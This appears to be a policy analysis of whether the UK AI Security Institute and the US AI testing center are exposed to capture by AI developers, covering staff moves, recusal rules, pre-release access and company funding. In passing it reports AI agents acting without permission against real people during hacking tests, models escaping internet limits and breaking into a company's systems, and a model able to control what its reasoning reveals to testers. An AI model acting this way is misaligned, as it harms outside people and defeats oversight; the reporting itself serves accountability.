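Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US center, left in February 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under Kelly the center made the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Kelly now heads a team called Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, a speaker's biography. On its own, Kelly's move is weak evidence of capture, because the agreements gave the center access it had no power to demand, and a director with no interest in a company job would have wanted them too. Kelly also left just after a change of president, when many appointees go. A reviewer would want to know the terms of the agreements and when the job talks began.

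The British government publishes where some departing officials go next. DSIT listed six senior officials who left in 2025, and two of them joined Anthropic. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, started there 18 days after leaving the civil service. James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, started the next day. DSIT (2026) listed four more leavers for the first three months of 2026, none of whom went to a frontier developer, which makes two out of ten over fifteen months.

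DSIT did not describe either McGregor or Lowe as AISI staff, so their cases are weak evidence about AISI. The published lists also cover only the two lowest grades of the senior civil service and advisers of similar rank, as DSIT notes. Most of AISI's researchers are probably below those grades, so the lists would not show them leaving for companies such as OpenAI.

Senior staff can also leave AISI for other government jobs. Ollie Ilott, a founding director of AISI, became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025, responsible for both AISI and the government's work on AI opportunities, according to DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

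Matt Clifford's case is more troubling for AISI, though nobody has accused him of anything improper. Clifford, a venture capitalist, helped build the taskforce that became AISI, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, from February 2025, lists him as a member of AISI's advisory board since November 2023, with no end date, and also calls him its vice-chair. In September 2026 he took a job managing international affairs at Anthropic, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). He intended to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research.

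Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and had agreed conditions in August, including recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, four days after the public announcement, and agreed to stay until 6 November.

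This correspondence was about ARIA. A reviewer of AISI needs to know whether Clifford still sat on its advisory board when he accepted the job, because a board member may learn about unpublished findings on Anthropic or its rivals. The 2025 declaration is too old to show this, so the reviewer should ask the Cabinet Office. Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, now advises Anthropic, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

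Paul Christiano appears to work for a developer and an institute at once. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He gave up a place on Anthropic's oversight body when he joined the US center in 2024, according to Financial News. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board and the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

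The foundation's announcement still called Christiano a senior technical adviser at the center, and a note at the end said he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Financial News reported that he had left the center but remained an adviser at a government safety office under the Commerce Department. The center is itself under the Commerce Department, so Financial News may have garbled the same arrangement, and the department could clear this up. If the foundation is right, his two posts overlap. Recusal keeps him away from the center's main work, but it cannot erase what he may already know about rival companies' unreleased models. It also leaves a very small organisation without one of its best-known experts for that work.

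Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the move was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptable, and he put that risk at 15 per cent over the next three years. Someone who had traded leniency for a board seat would be unlikely to write this. A critic on the forum LessWrong, commenting under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the critic, to act with less integrity, and expected Christiano to be less frank about the companies from now on. That would be a loss to public debate, but it is not evidence about the evaluations he worked on at the center.

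Collin Burns may have lost a post at an institute because of a past job at a developer. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns to direct the US center. Reports differ on how the appointment ended. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Daily Signal), reported that the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still in the hiring process. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that Burns was already the director, and that officials asked for a resignation once the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

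The accounts conflict on whether Burns ever held the post. Mitchell's article was corrected on a related point, because an earlier version said that Burns would leave the center. If the Post's account is right, the government removed a director over a tie to a company it was in dispute with at the time. In that case, a reviewer who found few former company employees at the center might be seeing the effects of that dispute rather than an effort to prevent capture.

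Secondment, in which a company lends an employee to a public body and usually goes on paying the salary, would be a closer tie than any former job. No secondment from a frontier developer to AISI or the US center is on public record, but other organisations have lent staff to AISI's former parent department. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and Faculty had placed people there. The Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to their old job. It took a journalist's investigation to uncover these arrangements, so the lack of a known secondment from a developer is only mildly reassuring. A freedom of information request for a list of AISI's secondees and their employers would be a better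 test.

### Does the prospect of a company job make officials lenient?

Studies of other agencies have reached different answers. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used much the same method as a reviewer of AISI would. It traced the careers of American federal and state bank regulators through a large number of public CVs and compared their moves with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for private jobs during booms. Both hiring into regulation and departures from it were higher when enforcement was intense, though the rise in departures was much smaller. If regulators earned jobs by going easy on banks, more of them should instead leave after lenient periods. Lucca and colleagues thought the pattern fitted a "schooling" explanation better than an exchange of favours: regulators learn complicated rules,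 and banks pay for that knowledge. The data describe flows of people, so they cannot show how any one regulator treated a future employer.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed individuals. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how tough each case was by the damages collected relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the commission named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had, on the whole, been tougher than their colleagues. Among lawyers based in Washington there was some evidence of the opposite.

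*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them, granting them between a tenth and a fifth more patents. Examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. Later patents cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that these patents were of lower quality.

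Differences between the jobs probably explain much of the disagreement. A patent examiner decides alone, and the decision is worth money to one identifiable firm. A generous decision looks much like an ordinary one, so nobody but the future employer is likely to notice the favour. The commission's lawyers work in open court, and defence firms want recruits with skill, which lawyers demonstrate by winning hard cases. A law firm gains little if a lawyer once went easy on another firm's client. The Washington result fits this explanation if contacts matter more there than courtroom skill, though that is a guess.

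By this reasoning, the prospect of a job at an AI company should affect an institute's staff differently at different stages of its work. A red-team researcher who breaks through OpenAI's safeguards in six hours has shown an ability that OpenAI would hire for, and OpenAI learns of the flaw in private, so being tough on the company also serves the researcher's ambition. The people who decide how a report describes the flaw, whether to publish it, and what to tell ministers are in a position more like the patent examiner's. They judge out of public view, and the company affected, which may be a future employer, can see whether the judgement favoured it. A reviewer with limited time should therefore study the careers of the few who sign off reports before those of the many who run tests.

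Tabakovic and Wollmann's method would be the right one to copy. For each senior official who left for a developer, a reviewer would compare how the official treated that developer with how the official treated others, and with how colleagues treated that developer. But an institute evaluates only a small number of models and doesn't pass or fail them, whereas a patent office grants or rejects hundreds of thousands of applications a year. With so few cases, the comparison could suggest which reports to read closely but could not produce a reliable statistic. The findings about booms at the banking agencies also suggest that AI institutes would be losing staff to developers now even if no company wanted to influence them.

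### The rules on recusal and later jobs

In Britain, the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply for two years after a senior official leaves and normally for one year after a more junior one does. Officials in the top grades must apply for approval of every new job. Others need it only in certain cases, such as when they had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years of service, or saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors. An AISI researcher who had tested OpenAI's models would meet the first condition by moving to OpenAI and the second by moving to Anthropic. So almost anyone who left AISI's testing teams for a developer should have to apply.

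The rules are less strict once someone has left. Except for the top grades, the leaver's own department decides the conditions, which can include a waiting period or a lobbying ban of up to two years. McGregor could not engage with the government at all for three months or lobby for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year, but the conditions expressly allowed work on the company's agreement with the government. Lowe's published conditions include no waiting period and no lobbying ban. Under Cabinet Office guidance, departments should also treat a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor. This is reasonable for a doctor who goes back to medicine, but at AISI it means that people who came from a developer may find it easier to go back to one.

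Departments publish their decisions only for senior grades. In *Advising on exits* (2025), the Civil Service Commission promised regular audits, starting in 2026, of how departments handle junior cases. These could give a reviewer the first independent check on AISI's researchers. Allott (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* that the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a government watchdog, found in July that the rules lacked meaningful sanctions. The watchdog recommended that the Cabinet Office look at penalties, including some for employers, and publish a register of serious breaches. The Civil Service Commission had opened its own consultation on changing the rules a month earlier (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*).

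American law is harsher on conflicts of interest but generally does not require a waiting period before someone takes a job. Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, or those of an organisation they serve as a director or a company with which they are negotiating a job. Violators can go to prison. Christiano's recusal from OpenAI matters therefore seems to be a legal duty, not just a courtesy. Evaluating a rival's model could also affect OpenAI's finances, which may be why he is staying out of all evaluations. Under separate ethics rules, officials should avoid matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part.

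Section 207 bars former officials for life from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally, and bars senior ones from lobbying their old agency for a year. Kelly probably could not represent Anthropic to the government on the testing agreement the center signed with the company. But section 207 restricts only contact with the government, so former officials may advise a new employer behind the scenes, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

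The Ethics and Integrity Commission warned that tougher rules could put talented people off public service. AISI has more reason than most to worry about this, because it already asks some recruits to give up most of their pay. Paying leavers to wait before starting a new job would be gentler than a ban, and the British rules already allow it. Six months' pay at AISI's top salary for non-leaders is £72,500, so paying ten leavers a year at that rate would cost £725,000, about 1 per cent of its budget.

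## How much do institutes depend on companies for access to models?

Even an institute whose staff had no ties to any company would need the companies' models, and AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Newspapers tend to report it when a developer refuses. They usually don't when a developer cuts the test from three weeks to three days, or supplies only the ordinary version with its safety filters on, because the institute can still truthfully say that it tested the model.

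This gives a developer leverage even if it never threatens anyone. Suppose AISI's managers are deciding whether to publish an embarrassing finding. They value publication at 1 unit and a test of the company's next model at 10, and they think publishing would raise the chance of losing that test by 15 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units, which is more than they would gain, so they tone the finding down. In general, managers who reason this way publish only if

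b > d × V

where b is the value of publishing, d is the added chance of losing access, and V is the value of that access.

V is large for AISI because few companies build the most capable models. d is harder to judge, because developers also gain from the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic changed its defences in response to government testers' findings. A company that shut AISI out would lose that help and would probably annoy the British government. If AISI's managers are confident that the companies want the tests too, d is close to zero and they have little reason to hold back. Outsiders can observe some of the access companies give AISI, but not what its managers believe.

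### What access includes

When a company says that an institute tested its model, it could mean a few days with the public chatbot or months of work with the company's engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, sorts access by how much the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the replies, as a customer would. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and its internal activity while it runs. Grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. As of January 2026, outsiders often had only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch. Some tests, including those by AISI and the US center,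 involved deeper access.

Anthropic described some of this deeper access in September 2025. According to Ticong, it gave government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations never released to the public, and internal security information. Anthropic also shared early safeguards and data from its classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful requests. OpenAI described similar work with AISI and the US center that autumn, and both companies called it voluntary, according to a law firm's note by Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

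The version of the model that an institute gets matters most. AISI needs to test a model with its safety filters on, to measure the product that customers will use, and with them off, to measure what the model could do if someone got past the filters or stole it. AISI explained in its August 2026 *Incident Report* that it tests for hacking ability with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. If a company withdrew the unfiltered version, it could still tell the public that AISI had tested the model, but AISI would know much less about the model's abilities.

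Testers also learn more if they can read a model's reasoning, the working text it writes before it answers. The reasoning may show, for example, that the model is behaving well because it suspects a test. This evidence may be getting less reliable. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report published with the models, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 one of the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. If models can hide their intentions when they reason, testers need other evidence, such as the models' internal activity, which requires white-box access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

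Some risks arise before there is a release to test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during the company's internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An institute that sees a model for two weeks before launch would probably miss this. The paper proposes that outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with roughly the access an employee has, as inspectors do in nuclear power, banking and drug manufacturing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026. A reviewer could compare the access a company gives AISI with the access it gives the outside testers it favors most. AISI should be able to explain why it has only a login if METR was allowed to work on site.

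### The written terms

Britain got its first access deals in June 2023, when several developers agreed to give the taskforce that became AISI priority access to their models for safety testing, according to Time. The US center has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since its first director was in charge. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to US reviews before release, according to The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

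The texts of these testing agreements do not appear to be public, and outsiders know about them mostly from announcements, company posts and newspapers. So it isn't publicly known whether any company has a contractual right to see AISI's findings before publication. Companies already see the security flaws that AISI finds, because they have to fix them, but a contractual right could let them see much more.

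If a reviewer obtained one of the agreements, a few clauses would matter most. A company's right to read a draft and comment within two weeks is normal, and auditors give their clients much the same right. A confidentiality clause is more dangerous if the company decides what counts as confidential, since it could then call an embarrassing paragraph a trade secret. A clause that requires the company's consent to publication would be a veto, and the reviewer could assume that the company had found every published report acceptable. The reviewer should also check whether the company can end the agreement without notice or a reason, because that would make d in the inequality larger. Outsiders can request the agreements under freedom-of-information law, and even a copy with the commercial details blacked out might show whether such clauses exist.

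### September and October 2026

The American government had begun to control access to American models some months before AISI lost access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred everyone who was not a US national from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them. The department lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). As the department relaxed the ban, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to cooperate with Washington on standards, protocols and model releases, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called the arrangement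 voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

AISI still got Mythos 5. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an AI agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. Ticong reported 19 such actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent used invented identities to try to get the person in charge of a real open-source project to accept harmful code, but a human rejected it. AISI published its account on 4 August. OpenAI's models were also involved, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that failures in its security controls and in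 the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside hacking tests.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, though comparable American organisations did get access. The Financial Times first reported this about a week later. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) describes it as the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before releasing a model. The company said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others "as quickly as possible". Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future.

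AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in September that AISI had not received Anthropic's latest model. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he said AISI kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither statement criticises Anthropic. An institute that hopes to get the next model has good reason to avoid criticising the developer, but so does any government during a negotiation.

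On 24 September Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and explained the policy by saying "Because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request reportedly also covered three more models that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched on 22 September, which customers could already use when the story came out, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

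The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep testing models before release. The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but AISI's access to new models was in doubt for 40 days, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any outcome would last. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the head of MI6 was still asking AI companies for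 testing before release on 5 December.

The White House's request explains Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from AISI better than retaliation does. On 9 September, two weeks before that explanation was available, a reviewer could have made a good case that Anthropic was punishing AISI. AISI had embarrassed the company on 4 August, and four weeks later the company withheld a model from it for the first time. Anthropic had neither explained the decision nor linked it to AISI's findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

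The new explanation doesn't fit perfectly. The American official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model that comes out", yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1. AISI had also tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had likewise limited to selected American organisations. The White House may have asked Anthropic first, or Anthropic may have been more cautious than OpenAI because of June's ban. Anthropic's pause on outside hacking tests may also have contributed. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company had only just resumed testing when Mythos 5.1 came out, but a general pause wouldn't explain why American testers got the model and British ones didn't. Anthropic may still have been retaliating even though OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra, since OpenAI's models accounted for at most two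 of the 19 actions and OpenAI had less reason to retaliate.

The American request is still the most likely cause, and the date Anthropic received it would largely settle the matter. If it came before 1 September, there is little reason to suspect retaliation. More generally, a third party can cut off an institute's access, so losing access does not by itself show that a company is applying pressure, and regaining it does not show that the company is friendly.

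The episode could have made AISI more cautious even if Anthropic did not intend to punish it. Managers who published a harsh report and then did not get access to the next model may suspect a connection, and may keep that in mind when writing the next report on Anthropic.

### Counting the models that AISI saw first

Much of the evidence on access is in system cards, the institutes' own posts and the press. The reviewer should list the models before finding out who tested them. A list drawn from AISI's publications would contain almost only models AISI tested, because AISI rarely writes about a model it didn't get. For each model, the reviewer can then look up the release date, read the part of the system card on external testing, and search the institute's website for the model's name. Some versions should be counted as one model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have the same weights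 and differ only in their safeguards, and the model became available to the public on 1 September.

System cards vary in how much they disclose. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It looks at how transparent the documents are and how far outsiders can verify them, which a reviewer of access also needs to know. Companies also revise their cards after publication, as Anthropic did to correct an error in this one, so a reviewer should keep dated copies.

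The 5.1 card gives unusually exact figures for some outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests, 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, and Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on two sets of tasks. No government body appears in that part of the card. This fits the reports that AISI missed the model, but would be weak evidence without them, because a company chooses whom to mention. If companies published such figures for AISI, a reviewer could see whether its access was shrinking from one model to the next.

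The table below covers the OpenAI and Anthropic models for which there is some public evidence about AISI's access. The entries for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview draw on The Decoder and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

| Model | Company | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April, selected partners only | Yes |
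| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | First half of the year | AISI tested it, but the timing is unclear |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | June | AISI tested it, but the timing is unclear |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 22 September | Unclear; the White House asked OpenAI to wait |
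| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Unclear; the White House asked OpenAI to wait |

Mythos Preview counts as tested before release because Anthropic never released it to the public, though AISI may have received it only when Anthropic announced it. On this evidence, AISI tested one or two of Anthropic's four models before release (25 to 50 per cent). For OpenAI, the figure is between one and four of four models (25 to 100 per cent), because OpenAI has not said whether it complied with the White House's request.

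These ranges depend heavily on which models are in the list. The table leaves out Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went first to a few partners that the US government had approved. Adding them as unknowns changes Anthropic's range to 17 to 67 per cent and OpenAI's to 20 to 100 per cent. The Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that a company had kept from AISI before launch. If that is right, AISI saw all the earlier ones before launch, which puts Anthropic at 67 per cent (four of six) and OpenAI at 60 per cent or more (at least three of five). I trust these higher figures more, but they rest on one sentence in one newspaper.

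A reviewer should not conclude from Anthropic's two refusals that it is less cooperative than OpenAI. Both came in the weeks when the White House was restricting access, and there is no clear sign of a difference between the companies before then. Models released since 12 October would be a better test of whether access has returned, and the table should also include Google's models.

The table doesn't show how many days before release AISI received each model, because the press reports and official statements behind it don't give the dates of receipt. AISI could fix this by publishing a log of each model's name and version, the date AISI received it, and the date of release. The log would reveal no vulnerabilities and require no new law. It would also discourage companies from quietly shortening the tests, because anyone could see that AISI was getting less time. If AISI's agreements forbid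 it to publish these dates, that would also be useful for a reviewer to know.

The same exercise would probably show a higher share for the US center, if the official's remark about every new model is accurate. The center cannot demand a model itself, but its parent department has already used export controls to force one off the market, so a developer that refused the center would be taking a considerable risk. Access therefore gives companies much less leverage over the US center than over AISI. But the administration can also use export controls for purposes unrelated to safety.

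### Should access be compulsory?

Some people who follow AISI think it should be able to demand models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The case for voluntary access is that companies are more candid when nobody forces them. In 2025, Anthropic described sharing unfinished models, classifier data and internal security information, which is more than a legislator would have thought to require. A company's engineers can talk freely to AISI's researchers because AISI can't fine anyone. If everything they said could become evidence in an enforcement case, lawyers would check each answer and the company would supply only what the law required. A statute would also go out of date quickly, while the two teams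 can agree on a new kind of test in an afternoon.

Europe's experience gives this argument some support. The Commission has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models since August, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and it did not get Mythos 5.1. AISI, which has no such power, had Mythos 5 by July. The comparison is loose because ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act and the Commission's powers were only weeks old.

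The weakness in the argument is that candour matters most when a company has bad news, which is when a voluntary arrangement is least reliable. A developer that has found something alarming a week before a launch worth billions has a strong reason to share less, and AISI couldn't tell that anything was missing. Inspectors in banking and nuclear power have legal powers and still learn a great deal from the firms they visit, so such powers don't have to end frank conversation. They don't prevent capture either, as the history of bank supervision shows.

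Parliament could also combine the two. A law could guarantee AISI minimum access, say four weeks with every major model, including a version without filters, and leave anything deeper to agreement. V would then shrink to the value of the extra access, so AISI would risk much less by publishing a harsh report. This seems to me better than either option alone, at least for reducing the companies' leverage.

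A British law would not have secured AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and the White House could have forbidden its export anyway. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called the episode "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found the precedent worrying because AISI has more capacity than the US center. When AISI loses access, the most thorough government testers don't see the model, and the Americans can't easily make up for it.

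## Who pays for the institutes, and what do companies contribute?

Besides withholding access, developers can give an institute money and computing power, and offer its government investment and cheap software. An outsider can trace money more easily than access, because governments publish their budgets and companies often announce their gifts.

### The core budgets

Taxpayers fund both institutes, and no published budget shows company money in the core funding of either. AISI's budget was £66 million for the financial year that ended in March 2026. DSIT, its parent department at the time, planned to give it £60 million a year for the next four years to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). DSIT agreed its own funding with the Treasury and Parliament, according to its annual report (DSIT, 2026).

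The chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI another £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but the Treasury did not say over what period. If the government spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year.

The US center's $10 million comes from Congress. It received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to the news site FedScoop. The money is part of $55 million that Congress gave NIST for its work on AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Associated Press reported on ABC News that the center has about an eighth as much money as AISI, whose current budget is £60 million (about $80 million). If AISI's budget rises to £100 million, the center will have about a thirteenth as much.

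A budget of $10 million would pay about 50 people at AISI's top salary for non-leaders and leave nothing for computers. An institute with that budget has to rely on companies for much of what it needs to run tests. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the center's budget to $100 million this year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need.

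### OpenAI's request for more American testing

OpenAI also wants the US center to have more money. Rozen of Reuters reported in June 2026 that Sam Altman would ask Congress to increase funding for AI testing at the Commerce Department. OpenAI wanted the department to hire more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. On the same visit, Altman argued against proposals to require government approval before developers release a model.

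On a generous reading, OpenAI wants competent testers because they find flaws that the company missed. A well-funded center would also depend less on what companies choose to explain. Congress would provide the money, so OpenAI would have no control over it.

A more suspicious reading is that OpenAI wants a tester that can't stop a launch. Generous funding for voluntary tests makes compulsory approval look less necessary, and a company can cite a government test in its marketing. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* compared the two requests and called the line between them "the whole argument".

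A company that sincerely believed voluntary testing works better would make both requests, so they don't show which reading is right. A reviewer might learn more from whether OpenAI has lobbied against requiring the US center to publish its findings again, which it has largely stopped doing. A company that wanted strong testing would have little reason to oppose that requirement.

### Company money in AISI's grant fund

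Companies contribute more directly to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI runs for outside research on alignment. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced another £12 million and several new partners, which brought the total to £27 million. The first round paid for about 60 projects in eight countries. Four large technology companies are among the backers, alongside public bodies, charities and investors:

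| Company | What it gave | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A grant | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Microsoft | Not specified | None; at most about £6.4 million |
| Anthropic | Computing resources, at least | None |

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the figure for OpenAI, and an earlier UK government press release gives the figure for AWS. Microsoft contributed at most what remains of the £12 million after OpenAI's grant, and that remainder also includes contributions from other new backers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic was providing computing resources, but no public source gives their value.

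OpenAI's grant is 21 per cent of the fund. If AWS gave its full £5 million, the two companies together provided 39 per cent, or 33 per cent if the fund's £27 million excludes the credits. The total company share is higher, because Microsoft and Anthropic also contributed. But the fund is small beside AISI's core budget of £126 million for the two financial years since April 2025. The £10.6 million from OpenAI and AWS would be about 8 per cent of the total if it were added to that budget.

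Even 8 per cent overstates AISI's dependence, because the money goes to outside researchers, not AISI's testers. The funding also looks like a one-off. In February the government promised to open a second round in the summer, but the website for AISI's *Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. If OpenAI withdrew its support, some academics would lose their grants, but AISI could go on testing OpenAI's models.

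Influence is more likely to come through the choice of projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant, which the charity Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer, did not influence the selection process. The grant paid for more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. This is plausible, since the process existed before OpenAI joined. A reviewer could check it by asking AISI for the ranked list of proposals from before the grant.

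Two of the fund's seven expert advisers also have ties to developers. Zico Kolter was on OpenAI's board when the fund began, according to Transformer, and Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute discloses Levine's post on the project's website but lists Kolter only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers guide the fund's direction and don't judge models, so this is a small matter, but the institute could easily disclose Kolter's tie too.

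### Pricing credits and free software

Cash is simple to price, but companies prefer to give credits for their own products. A credit's face value is usually what an ordinary customer would pay. The recipient may not use all of it, and might have negotiated a lower price or bought less if it had been spending its own money. So a reviewer can estimate the value to the recipient as

value = face value × share used × (price the recipient would have paid ÷ list price)

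The AI Biosecurity Lab, a new government laboratory separate from AISI, shows how much the companies' share of funding depends on how their credits are valued. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertises up to £300 million from the government and companies. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access. At face value, the companies are providing two-thirds of the total. If the lab used half of the credits and would otherwise have paid half the list price, they would be worth £50 million, or a third of a £150 million total. They would cost the companies even less, because running a model normally costs less than its list price.

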